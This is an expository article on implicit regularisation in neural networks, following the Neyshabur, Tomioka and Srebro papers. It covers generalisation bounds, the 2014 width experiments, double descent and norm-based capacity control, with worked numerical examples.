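# Implicit regularisation by the training algorithm in neural networks: the research programme of Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro

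## How learning theory explained generalisation before 2014

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights so that the function fits a collection of examples, such as images with their labels. The network is useful only if it also generalises, meaning that it gives right answers on new inputs. Modern networks often have more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the examples perfectly, and some of them do badly on new inputs. Implicit regularisation, or implicit bias, is the tendency of training to favour some of these settings over others because of the algorithm itself rather than a penalty in the objective.

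Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, suggested that implicit regularisation by the training algorithm, rather than a limit on the number of weights, explains why large networks generalise. This went against older learning theory based on the number of weights, but drew on older theory based on their size.

### Training error, test error and capacity

The standard set-up assumes that the m training examples come independently from one unknown distribution, and that future examples come from the same distribution. The training error of a predictor is the fraction of the m examples that it gets wrong. Its expected error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong, and the test error, measured on a separate set of examples, estimates that probability. Neyshabur's doctoral thesis, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), defines the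 generalisation error as the expected error minus the training error. A predictor that memorises the training labels has zero training error but may do no better than guessing on new examples.

If someone fixes the predictor before seeing the data, this gap is easy to control. The training error is then an average over m independent trials, and Hoeffding's inequality says that the expected error exceeds it by t or more with probability at most e^(−2mt²). A learning algorithm, however, picks its predictor after seeing the data, and among many candidates one may look good by luck. The guarantee therefore has to hold for all the candidates at once. The set of candidates is the hypothesis class. For a network, it contains every function that the architecture can compute with some setting of its weights. If the class has N members, the probability that at least one of them misleads is at most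 N·e^(−2mt²). Setting this equal to a small δ and solving for t gives a bound that holds for every member with probability at least 1 − δ:

expected error ≤ training error + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the added term is 0.024. A network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has up to 2^32,000 settings. With the same 10,000 examples, its added term is 1.05, so the bound guarantees nothing, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

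Capacity is roughly the number of examples a class needs before low training error guarantees low test error. In the bound above, it grows with ln N. Neyshabur also describes it as roughly the largest number of examples the class can fit even when the labels are random.

To keep capacity low, the designer has to restrict the class of functions in advance to the kind they expect. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this restriction an inductive bias in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014). Neyshabur and colleagues use the term more broadly, for anything that restricts predictors to be simple or merely encourages them to be, so it can include a bias that comes from the training algorithm.

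### Feed-forward networks and gradient descent

In a feed-forward network, signals pass only from earlier layers to later ones. With d inputs, one hidden layer of H units and k outputs, the j-th output is

y[j] = Σ_h v_hj · max(⟨u_h, x⟩, 0)

Here ⟨u_h, x⟩ is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight into unit h, and v_hj is the weight from unit h to output j. The function max(z, 0) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A unit with incoming weights (1, 2) gives 1 on the input (3, −1), because 3 − 2 = 1, and gives 0 on the input (1, −1), where the sum is −1. The network has width H and depth two, counting layers of weights. It has H(d + k) weights, which comes to 110,000 for 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 10 outputs.

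Training minimises a loss, a smooth measure of misfit such as the squared difference between output and label. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights, usually random, and repeats the update

w_new = w_old − η·∇L(w_old)

where the gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss in each weight and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient from a few randomly chosen examples at a time, which makes each step much cheaper.

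### Why theory predicted overfitting

The expected error of a trained network has two parts. The approximation error is the lowest expected error of any function the network can represent. The estimation error is the additional error from choosing a function based on a limited sample. Adding hidden units cannot raise the approximation error, because setting the extra weights to zero recovers the smaller network. But it increases capacity, which raises the bounds on estimation error. On this account, test error first falls as the network grows and then rises, in a U-shaped curve.

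Polynomials show how extra parameters can lead to overfitting. Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) fits polynomials of degree 3 and degree 8 to data generated from a degree-3 polynomial with a little noise. The degree-8 polynomial fits the training points more closely but predicts worse. It has nine coefficients, enough to pass through any nine points with different x-values, noise included. With a tenth coefficient, infinitely many polynomials pass through the same nine points, and the data give no reason to prefer one, even though they can differ by any amount between the points. By the same reasoning, a network with more weights than the data can determine should overfit, but the 2014 experiments on network size contradicted this prediction.

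The reasoning assumes that the algorithm might return any function that fits the training data.

### Counting weights: the VC dimension

A bound in terms of ln N is no use for real-valued weights, because N is infinite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the number of functions with the number of ways in which the functions can label a finite set of points. A class of functions shatters a set of points if its members produce every assignment of two labels to those points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, straight lines in the plane can separate three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways. They cannot do this for any four points. If the points are the corners of a square, for instance, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension is therefore three, and a line classifier also has three parameters (two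 weights and an offset). In the resulting guarantee, the VC dimension times ln m replaces ln N, up to constants.

The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights, W. If the units output only 0 or 1, it is of order W·log W; Cover (1968) and Baum and Haussler (1989) proved the upper bound. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues proved an upper bound of order W·L·log W for ReLU networks with L layers, and built networks that nearly reach it, in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017). Their construction stores many labels in the binary digits of a single weight and uses later layers to read them out, so the VC dimension can exceed the number of weights.

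So the 110,000-weight network above would need a training set on the order of 110,000 examples or more. But Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than ...*, remarked that networks often did well with training sets considerably smaller than the number of weights. Bartlett also noted that if the algorithm and the error estimate use only the proportion of training examples misclassified, there are distributions for which no one can improve the VC bound by more than logarithmic factors. A better guarantee therefore has to use more information than whether each example was classified correctly.

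### Measuring weights: norms and margins

That something is how decisively the predictor is right. With labels +1 and −1 and a single output f(x), the margin on an example is y·f(x), which is positive when the sign is correct and large when the output is far from zero. Bounds that use margins need a measure of capacity for real-valued functions, and the usual one is Rademacher complexity. Toss a fair coin for each of the m inputs to get random signs σ_i = ±1, find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the signs, and average over the coin tosses:

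R_m(F) = E_σ [ sup_{f in F} (1/m) Σ_i σ_i f(x_i) ]

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise on a given set of inputs. It is 1 for a class of ±1-valued functions that can produce every labelling of the inputs, and 0 for a class with a single function. Bartlett and Mendelson's *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (2002) defines it with a factor of 2/m and an absolute value, so constants differ between papers. The paper also shows that bounds of this type are never much worse than VC bounds and can be considerably better.

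For linear predictors f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ the calculation takes a few lines. Suppose that the weight vector has l_2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) at most B, and that every input has l_2 norm at most X. The best w for given signs points along the vector Σ σ_i x_i, so the supremum equals (B/m) times the length of that vector. The expected squared length is Σ ‖x_i‖², because independent signs cancel the cross terms on average, and this is at most mX². Hence

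R_m ≤ BX/√m

The number of inputs, which is also the number of weights, no longer appears. Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari (2008), in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, turned this into a margin bound. For any γ > 0, the expected error is at most the fraction of training examples with margin below γ, plus 4BX/(γ√m), plus smaller terms. With X = 1, B = 10, γ = 1 and a million examples, the main term is 0.04, whether the predictor has a hundred weights or a hundred million. Only the ratio B/γ matters, because doubling w doubles both its norm and every margin. If one instead limits the l_1 norm of the weights (the sum of their absolute values) and the largest entry of each input, the bound depends on the dimension again, but only through the square root of its logarithm.

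Bartlett's 1996 paper carried this idea over to networks. It treats sigmoid units, whose output is a smooth, bounded function of the weighted sum, and assumes that the absolute weights belonging to each unit add up to at most A. It replaces the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension, which counts a set of points as shattered only if the functions can realise every labelling with room to spare, by at least γ on each point. A two-layer network with unlimited hidden units but bounded weights has infinite VC dimension, yet its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every γ. For ℓ layers and n inputs, the resulting bound on the misclassification probability is an error estimate from the training set plus a term of order

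(cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2) · √((log n)/m)

with c a constant and some logarithmic factors left out. The number of hidden units does not appear. Bartlett offered an intuition for part of the result: small weights keep a sigmoid in the nearly straight middle of its curve, where the network behaves much like a linear predictor. The result also supported two habits of practitioners that keep weights small, weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) and early stopping.

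The result was a limited precedent. The bound grows rapidly with depth. With cA = 2, the first factor is 8 for two layers and 32,768 for five. The proof needs bounded activations, and Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, point out that the bound does not apply to ReLU networks, for which norm bounds came in 2015. The result also covers only the case where the algorithm has found small weights, and does not explain why an algorithm without any penalty on the weights would find them.

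### One equation, three solutions

Linear regression is a case where one can work out the answer by hand. Take a single training example with input (1, 2) and label 5. A linear predictor with weights (w1, w2) fits it exactly when

w1 + 2·w2 = 5

The equation w1 + 2·w2 = 5 has two unknowns, so its solutions form a line. Let the loss be ½(w1 + 2·w2 − 5)². Its gradient is the residual, w1 + 2·w2 − 5, times the input (1, 2).

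At (0, 0), the residual is −5 and the gradient is (−5, −10). A step of size 0.1 moves the weights to (0.5, 1), where the output is 2.5. The next step moves them to (0.75, 1.5), where the output is 3.75. Each step halves the residual, and the weights approach (1, 2).

If gradient descent starts from (3, −1), the output is initially 1 and has to rise by 4. Every step is still along (1, 2), and moving by t·(1, 2) raises the output by 5t, so the total movement is t = 0.8 and gradient descent ends at (3.8, 0.6).

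Greedy coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope. At zero the slopes are −5 for w1 and −10 for w2, so it changes w2. The slope in w2 stays twice the slope in w1, so w1 never changes and the method ends at (0, 2.5).

| Method and start | Final weights | l_2 norm | l_1 norm | Output on new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 3 | 1 |
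| Gradient descent from (3, −1) | (3.8, 0.6) | 3.85 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Greedy coordinate descent from (0, 0) | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

All three have zero training error but give different predictions for the new input. The hypothesis class, the data and the loss were the same each time. Only the algorithm and the starting point changed, so they account for the difference in predictions.

Gradient descent from zero reaches the solution with the smallest l_2 norm. Every gradient is a multiple of the input (1, 2), so the weights stay on the line through zero in that direction, which meets the line of solutions only at (1, 2). Every solution has the form (1, 2) + s·(2, −1), because moving along (2, −1) does not change the output. The two vectors are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the squared norm is 5 + 5s², which is smallest at s = 0. The other two rows of the table correspond to s = 1.4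 and s = −0.5.

The argument works for any number of examples. Let the rows of a matrix X be the inputs, with more weights than examples and linearly independent rows. Starting from zero, gradient descent can only reach weights of the form w = Xᵀα, a combination of the inputs. Fitting the labels y then requires XXᵀα = y, which has exactly one solution, and Pythagoras again shows that this w has the smallest l_2 norm of any weights that fit. If gradient descent starts elsewhere, its limit is the solution closest to the starting point in l_2 distance. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, note that the result does not depend on the step size, provided training converges to a fit. It also holds for SGD and, from a zero start, for gradient descent with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one.

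In the third row of the table, coordinate descent ends at (0, 2.5), the solution with the smallest l_1 norm. It does not always do this, however. Gunasekar and colleagues explain that on some problems it ends at a solution with a larger l_1 norm than necessary.

A small norm does not reliably predict a low test error either. Zhang and colleagues computed minimum-norm fits to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a kernel method, which is linear regression on transformed inputs. The fit to the raw images had a norm of 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the test error fell to 0.6%. This is consistent with the margin bound, which also depends on the margin and the length of the inputs, because preprocessing can change both. But it means that norms are hard to compare across representations of the data.

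## The 2014 experiments: larger networks without overfitting

Neyshabur and colleagues tested the U-shaped curve by training networks that differed only in width. Each network had one hidden layer of ReLU units. The training sets were 50,000 images from MNIST and 40,000 from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The experimenters shrank every image to 100 pixels, so an MNIST network had 110 weights per hidden unit, 100 incoming and 10 outgoing.

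They trained with SGD and momentum on batches of 100 images, starting from Gaussian random weights. The step size began at 0.1 and shrank by 1% after each pass through the data. They used no weight decay or dropout (switching off random units during training), and they trained to convergence. They also recorded the test error that early stopping would have given, using 10,000 separate validation images to choose the stopping point.

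The usual loss for classification would have made "convergence" hard to define. If the network gives label i the score s_i, and c is the correct label, the cross-entropy loss is

ℓ(s, c) = ln Σ_i exp(s_i − s_c)

The correct label contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum and every other label adds something positive, so the loss is always above zero and approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore replaced exp(x) with e^(−11)·(x + 13)²/4 for x between −13 and −11, and with 0 for x below −13. The quadratic has the same value and slope as exp(x) at −11. The modified loss is zero once the correct score exceeds every other score by at least 13, and for ten labels it differs from the original by at most 0.00003. A network can then reach a global minimum, and networks of different widths that reach zero loss have fitted the data equally well.

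On MNIST, 32 hidden units (3,520 weights) were enough for zero training error. Wider networks could not improve on this, but their test error kept falling. It did not rise even in networks with 455 or more hidden units, which had more weights than there were training images. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10.

### What the controls rule out

Wider networks might do better because they can represent the true labelling more accurately. In that case a falling approximation error could hide a rising estimation error. To rule this out, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a small network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, on all the images, including the test images. They then replaced every label with the small network's prediction. Any network at least that wide can represent these "censored" labels exactly, so its approximation error is zero. The test error still fell as the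 networks grew past the size needed for zero training error. However, the new labels came from a network trained by gradient descent, so they may suit gradient descent unusually well.

The labels may also have been too clean for overfitting to raise test error. To test this, the experimenters changed 5% of the censored labels at random. A network with zero training error has memorised these wrong labels, and a wider network has more freedom to distort its other predictions while fitting them. The networks still did not overfit significantly, and test error again fell as width increased.

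Adding weight decay, with its strength chosen on validation data, improved the test error slightly. The improvement was small, which suggests that something was already limiting capacity. Larger networks still did better than smaller ones, so the benefit of width did not depend on training without a penalty.

These three controls used only 2,000 training images each, averaged over five runs, so they are weaker evidence than the main experiment.

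The remaining control replaced SGD with batch conjugate gradient, which computes each gradient from the whole training set and combines it with the previous search direction. The paper reports "almost identical behavior" in one sentence, without figures. Because conjugate gradient does not sample examples at random, this result is evidence against the idea that the randomness of SGD prevents overfitting.

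The conjugate gradient run does not show that the choice of algorithm matters, because two quite different methods gave nearly the same result. There are at least two possible explanations. The methods may share a preference, as they do in linear regression. Every conjugate gradient step from zero is a combination of gradients, so on w1 + 2·w2 = 5 the method ends at (1, 2), just as gradient descent does. Or the preference could come from the architecture and the small random initial weights, which the two runs had in common. Neyshabur, Tomioka and colleagues repeat the conjugate gradient remark in a later summary of the programme, *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), and predict that different optimisers will regularise differently. The conjugate gradient run does not support that prediction. Testing it requires optimisers with known and different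 preferences, such as gradient descent and coordinate descent in the linear example.

### The argument for hidden capacity control

The 2014 paper's inference runs roughly as follows.

1. Minimising the training error, with no other restriction, means searching the whole hypothesis class of the architecture. The capacity of that class grows with the number of weights.
2. If this capacity determined the estimation error, test error would rise once extra units stopped improving the fit.
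3. Test error fell instead, even on censored labels, where extra units could not reduce the approximation error.
4. A wide network has many global minima, and most of them would overfit badly.
5. Training reached minima that generalise, although nothing in the objective favoured them.
6. So the optimisation itself favours minima of low complexity, in some sense still to be found.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro suggested that the relevant complexity might be a norm of the weights. They added that a wider network may contain solutions of lower complexity than a narrow one, which would explain why test error falls as width increases instead of staying level.

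The experiments support the first half of the argument well. The weak point is the claim that "the vast majority" of global minima "would horribly overfit", because the paper reports no test of it. Bad minima certainly exist, since a wide enough network can fit the training images and also fit wrong labels on thousands of other images, but they need not be the majority. If most minima generalised well, an algorithm that picked one at random would usually find a good one, and the explanation would lie in the architecture. Neyshabur repeated the claim in the 2017 thesis, although its introduction says only that many global minima generalise badly. Later researchers tested the stronger claim by drawing weights at random.

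### Why a small network that fits is not enough

The paper also gives a second, computational reason for seeking a different inductive bias. A network of size on the order of T² can represent any function that a computer can evaluate in time T, so small networks are expressive. One possible explanation for the success of neural networks is therefore that small networks describe the real world well, and larger ones are merely easier to train.

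Hardness results count against this explanation. Minimising the training error is NP-hard even with three hidden units. More importantly, under certain assumptions no efficient algorithm can learn every function that a small network can compute, even if the algorithm is allowed to output a much larger network or another kind of predictor.

The proof uses intersections of half-spaces. A half-space is the set of inputs x with ⟨w, x⟩ > 0, and an intersection contains the inputs that satisfy k such conditions at once. If all inputs and weights are +1 or −1, then ⟨w, x⟩ is a whole number, and the difference

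max(⟨w, x⟩, 0) − max(⟨w, x⟩ − 1, 0)

is 1 inside the half-space and 0 outside. Two ReLU units therefore test one condition. The sum over k pairs equals k exactly on the intersection, so a threshold on the output recognises it. An efficient method for learning all networks with 2k hidden units would also learn all intersections of k half-spaces, which the assumptions rule out.

The assumption behind the 2014 version turned out to be false. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz had conjectured that no efficient algorithm can certify that certain random systems of constraints have no solution. *How to refute a random CSP* (Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer, 2015) gave such an algorithm, which covers the systems behind the half-space result. Daniely acknowledged in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) that the assumption had been "rather speculative". Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz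 meanwhile recovered much of the result from a more standard assumption about random logical formulas. According to the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), the hardness result now holds when the number of half-spaces grows faster than the logarithm of the number of inputs. The 2014 theorem had required only that the number grow without limit, however slowly.

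The argument therefore also holds for slightly larger networks. It is a worst-case argument about algorithms that must succeed on every distribution of inputs. Real images may be much easier to learn, but then the explanation must include whatever makes them easier, because the existence of a small network that fits them is not enough.

### The analogy with matrix factorisation

Neyshabur and colleagues removed the ReLU to suggest what the hidden complexity might be. The network then computes y = Wx with W = VUᵀ, where U holds the incoming weights of the H hidden units and V the outgoing ones. Such a network can represent every matrix of rank at most H and no others, so limiting the number of hidden units limits the rank. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions.

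The alternative is to allow any number of hidden units and limit the size of the weights. If the penalty is half the sum of all squared weights, the cheapest way to build W costs

‖W‖_tr = min over W = VUᵀ of ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²)

where ‖U‖² is the sum of the squared entries of U. This minimum is the trace norm, also called the nuclear norm, and it equals the sum of the singular values of W. The diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0 has rank 1 and trace norm 3. Changing the 0 to 0.1 doubles the rank but raises the trace norm only to 3.1. Rank counts a barely used direction as much as an important one, while the trace norm charges each direction by its strength.

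By 2014, researchers had considerable experience with both restrictions. With most losses, fitting a matrix of limited rank is intractable, and local search often gets stuck. Limiting the trace norm instead makes the problem tractable because the trace norm is convex. This means that its value at a weighted average of two matrices is at most the same weighted average of their values. Even local search on U and V reaches a global minimum if H is large enough and the objective includes the norm penalty. A low trace norm also guarantees generalisation, and in many applications it had worked better than low rank.

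By analogy with the matrix methods, a ReLU network may succeed because a solution with small overall norm fits the data, however many units the network has. The natural model would then be an infinitely wide network with bounded norm. A finite network would approximate it, and adding units would improve the approximation, which is consistent with the falling test error. However, the designer adds a norm penalty in the matrix methods, and the 2014 experiments had none. A separate line of research later examined whether gradient descent minimises a norm without an explicit penalty.

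### Weight decay as an l_1 penalty

If training did have the effect of weight decay, what kind of function would it prefer? For a ReLU network with one output, the paper gives an exact answer. Let u_h be the incoming weight vector of unit h and v_h its outgoing weight. Weight decay adds to the loss λ times

½ Σ_h (‖u_h‖² + v_h²)

For any two non-negative numbers a and b, ½(a − b)² ≥ 0, and expanding the square gives

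½(a² + b²) ≥ ab

with equality only when a = b. This is the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means, applied to a² and b². Taking a = ‖u_h‖ and b = |v_h| for each unit shows that the weight decay term is at least Σ_h ‖u_h‖·|v_h|.

Rescaling attains this lower bound. Multiplying u_h by a positive number c and dividing v_h by c leaves the product ‖u_h‖·|v_h| unchanged, and also the network's function, because max(cz, 0) = c·max(z, 0). Choosing c = √(|v_h| / ‖u_h‖) makes the two factors equal and reduces the penalty to their product. If either factor is zero, the unit contributes nothing to the output, so all its weights can be set to zero. At a minimum of the penalised loss, ‖u_h‖ therefore equals |v_h| for every unit.

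For example, a unit with incoming norm 4 and outgoing weight 1 has a penalty of ½(16 + 1) = 8.5. Rescaling with c = ½ makes the norm and the weight both 2, which lowers the penalty to ½(4 + 4) = 4 without changing the unit's contribution.

A different rescaling gives every unit an incoming norm of 1. The example unit then has an outgoing weight of 4. The sum Σ_h ‖u_h‖·|v_h| over all units becomes Σ_h |v_h|, the l_1 norm of the top layer. So weight decay on both layers leads to the same minimising functions as an l_1 penalty on the top layer alone, with incoming norms limited to 1.

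The difference matters because an l_1 penalty tends to switch units off. Suppose two hidden units with incoming norm 1 produce the values 1 and 2 on the only training example, and the label is 5. To fit the label, the outgoing weights must satisfy w1 + 2·w2 = 5. If the hidden layer is fixed, a small squared penalty on the outgoing weights leads to a solution near (1, 2), which uses both units. If the lengths of the incoming vectors can also change and weight decay applies to both layers, it acts as an l_1 penalty on the effective weights and favours a solution near (0, 2.5), which leaves the first unit unused.

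### Infinitely many hidden units

With the l_1 form, the infinitely wide network can be described precisely as a version of the *convex neural networks* that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2005. The hidden layer contains a unit for every possible incoming weight vector of norm at most 1. Training chooses only the outgoing weights, and the penalty is the sum of their absolute values. The output is linear in the outgoing weights, so the problem is convex if the loss is convex.

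The convex neural network can use infinitely many hidden units, but it has an optimal solution that uses at most m + 1, where m is the number of training examples. A finite network with trainable hidden units can copy that solution. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that once a network has more than m hidden units, training it with weight decay has the same optimum as training the convex neural network. Adding more units cannot lower the penalised loss further. With several outputs, the penalty becomes the sum of the norms of the units' outgoing weight vectors. Without the ReLU, it reduces to the trace norm, as the matrix analogy suggested.

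The theorem does not directly cover the main experiments. It requires 50,001 hidden units for 50,000 images, while 32 were enough to fit MNIST. It also describes the best solution of a penalised problem, and the main experiments had no penalty. Convexity does not make the problem easy either, because the search is over infinitely many outgoing weights. For example, in the half-space networks from the hardness proof, with D inputs, each of the 2k units has an incoming norm of about √D and an outgoing weight of ±1, so the l_1 penalty is only about 2k√D. These functions have a modest norm but are still hard to learn, so a small norm alone cannot explain why training succeeds.

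### Double descent

In the 2014 experiments, test error kept falling as the networks grew. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that test error first follows the classical U-shape as the model grows, reaching a peak near the interpolation threshold (the size at which the model can just fit the training data). It then falls again, often below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern double descent. Similar curves had appeared decades before, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces them to work by the physicist Manfred Opper.

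One of Belkin and colleagues' experiments closely resembled the 2014 set-up. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images, using the squared loss. With this loss, the network had to match ten target numbers per image, or 40,000 in all. The peak came at about 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 hidden units.

They examined the cause more directly in a model with a fixed, random hidden layer, where training is linear regression on the hidden units' outputs. When many solutions fitted the training data, they chose the one with the smallest l_2 norm. With 10,000 images and 10,000 random features, the fitted model was useless as a classifier, and the norm of its coefficients peaked. Adding more features reduced both the norm and the test error.

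A single training example with label 5 shows why the norm falls. With one weight and input 1, the only solution is w1 = 5. Adding input features keeps that solution, with the new weights set to zero, but also allows solutions with a smaller norm.

| Input features | Smallest-norm weights | l_2 norm | Change in the weights if the label is wrong by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) | (5) | 5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 0.22 |
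| (1, 2, 2) | (0.56, 1.11, 1.11) | 1.67 | 0.17 |

The last column gives the length of the change. A label error changes the weights most when there are barely enough weights to fit the data.

*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) offers a similar intuition for deep networks. At the threshold, effectively only one model fits the training data, and making it fit noisy labels ruins its predictions on other inputs. Beyond the threshold, many models fit, and SGD finds one that fits the noise with less harm to its other predictions. If so, implicit regularisation can have little effect at the threshold, because the algorithm has almost no choice of solution.

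Clean labels are a likely reason the 2014 experiments showed no peak in test error. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023) trained two-layer networks on 4,000 MNIST images with the cross-entropy loss. With the original labels, training error reached zero at about 15 hidden units, and test error fell steadily as the networks widened. When they randomised 10% or 20% of the labels, a peak appeared. On CIFAR-10, Nakkiran and colleagues found a plateau without added label noise, which grew into a peak as they added noise. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they found a peak even with the original labels.

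In the 2014 control with 5% noise, the noise may have been too weak to produce a visible peak, or the peak may have fallen between the widths tested. Belkin and colleagues point out that the peak occupies a narrow range of sizes, so a coarse series of widths can miss it.

The location of the peak also fits the 2014 claim that the number of weights is the wrong measure of capacity. Gu and colleagues' networks reached zero training error with about 12,000 weights, while networks trained with the squared loss had needed 40,000 for the same number of images. Nakkiran and colleagues instead define the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error. This number depends on the labels, the optimiser and the training time as well as the architecture. They observed unusual behaviour when it was close to the number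 of training examples. For a large enough network, test error can therefore rise and fall again during a single training run. Some translation models also did worse with 4.5 times as many training sentences, because the larger set brought the number of examples close to their effective model complexity.

Double descent shows that adding units can hurt, contrary to the simplest reading of the 2014 curves. The classical account often works below the threshold, and a larger network can be worse near it. The second descent, past the threshold, is consistent with the suggestion that wider networks contain simpler solutions. But Belkin and colleagues imposed the smallest-norm choice in their random-feature model, so their experiment shows the effect of choosing such solutions, not that SGD tends to find them when all the layers are trained. The peak is not evidence of implicit regularisation either.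 *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (2020) treats the peak and the lack of overfitting in very large networks as independent phenomena, which earlier studies had observed separately.

In practice the peak is often absent. Nakkiran and colleagues found that stopping training at the best moment usually removes it, although it remained in one set of networks on CIFAR-100. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, write that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because ordinary training includes enough regularisation. Theorists can calculate the whole curve for linear regression, random features and kernel methods, but according to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), there is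 still no complete theory for deep networks.

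## 2015: bounding capacity by the size of the weights

The 2014 hypothesis was that small weights limit a network's capacity, however many units it has, and that training finds small weights even when the objective does not penalise large ones. In *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) worked out which measures of weight size make the first claim true for ReLU networks.

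Earlier guarantees that did not depend on width covered few cases. Bartlett's 1996 theorem and its successors required a limit on the sum of the absolute values of the weights entering each unit. With a limit on the sum of their squares instead, a width-free guarantee existed only for two-layer networks. Weight decay, the most common penalty in practice, had no such guarantee for deep networks.

### Group norms and layer products

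Neyshabur and colleagues put all these limits into one family. A group norm first takes the l_p norm of the weights entering each unit, and then the l_q norm of the resulting list of numbers, one per unit:

μ_{p,q} = ( Σ_v ( Σ_u |w_uv|^p )^(q/p) )^(1/q)

Here w_uv is the weight from unit u to unit v. If q = p, the grouping makes no difference and μ is the l_p norm of all the weights together. If p = q = 2, μ is the square root of the quantity that weight decay penalises. If q = ∞, μ is the largest of the norms for individual units, so a limit on μ applies to every unit separately.

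For example, suppose two hidden units have incoming weights (3, 4) and (0, 1), and the output unit has incoming weights (1, 2). The l_2 norms of the three units are 5, 1 and 2.24. The overall l_2 norm is √(25 + 1 + 5) = 5.57, and the per-unit l_2 norm is 5.

The group norm adds up contributions from different layers, but a network multiplies the effects of its layers. The paper therefore also defines a layer product. If N_k is the group norm of layer k alone, then for a network of depth d

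γ_{p,q} = N_1 · N_2 · … · N_d

(This γ is unrelated to the margin γ in the bounds for linear predictors.) In the example with p = q = 2, the layers have norms 5.10 and 2.24, whose product is 11.40.

For ReLU networks, limiting μ and limiting γ lead to the same classes of functions. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the average of the numbers N_k^q is at least their geometric mean, which gives

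μ_{p,q} ≥ d^(1/q) · (γ_{p,q})^(1/d)

with equality when all layers have the same norm. A ReLU network can always reach equality by rescaling its layers, which leaves the function unchanged. In the example, shrinking the first layer and enlarging the second until both have norm 3.38 lowers μ from 5.57 to 4.78 and leaves γ at 11.40. So a function has a representation with μ at most M exactly when it has one with γ at most (M/d^(1/q))^d.

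### The bound and its width factor

Consider all the functions that a ReLU network of depth d and width H can compute with a layer product of at most G. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that the Rademacher complexity of this class satisfies

R_m ≤ G · ( 2 · H^[1/p* − 1/q]+ )^(d−1) · R_lin

Here p* is the dual exponent of p, defined by 1/p + 1/p* = 1, and [z]+ means max(z, 0). R_lin is the Rademacher complexity of linear predictors whose weights have l_p norm at most 1. For p = 2, it is at most X/√m, where X is the largest l_2 norm of an input. The bound is thus the linear bound with G in place of the weight norm B, multiplied by an extra factor for each layer after the first.

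The proof removes one layer at a time from the top, by induction. With the random signs fixed, c_j measures how well the output of hidden unit j agrees with them.

1. The output unit forms a weighted sum of the hidden outputs. By Hölder's inequality, the best weights of a given l_p norm achieve an agreement equal to that norm times the l_p* norm of the list (c_1, …, c_H).
2. The layer below has a limited group norm to share among its H units. If q ≤ p*, it is best to spend everything on a single unit. If q > p*, spreading the weights over all H units can do better, by a factor of at most H^(1/p* − 1/q).
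3. What remains is a single unit with a ReLU on top. A standard contraction lemma says that removing the ReLU costs at most a factor of 2. The result is a network of depth d − 1.

After d − 1 rounds only a linear predictor is left.

Two cases with p = 2 and H = 100 show how step 2 works. Under a per-unit limit of 1, all 100 units can copy the best one. If that unit's agreement is c, the list has 100 entries equal to c and an l_2 norm of 10c. Under an overall limit of 1, the squared norms of the units have to sum to 1, so each copy has norm 1/10 and agreement c/10. The l_2 norm of the list is then c, the same as for one unit.

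The width drops out when 1/p* ≤ 1/q. Since 1/p* = 1 − 1/p, this is the condition

1/p + 1/q ≥ 1

Overall l_1 and l_2 limits and a per-unit l_1 limit satisfy this condition, but a per-unit l_2 limit does not, because 1/2 + 0 is less than 1. For depth 3 and width 100, the factor multiplying G·R_lin is 2² = 4 with overall l_2 control and (2 · 10)² = 400 with per-unit l_2 control. The bound shrinks as 1/√m, so offsetting this 100-fold difference takes 10,000 times as many examples.

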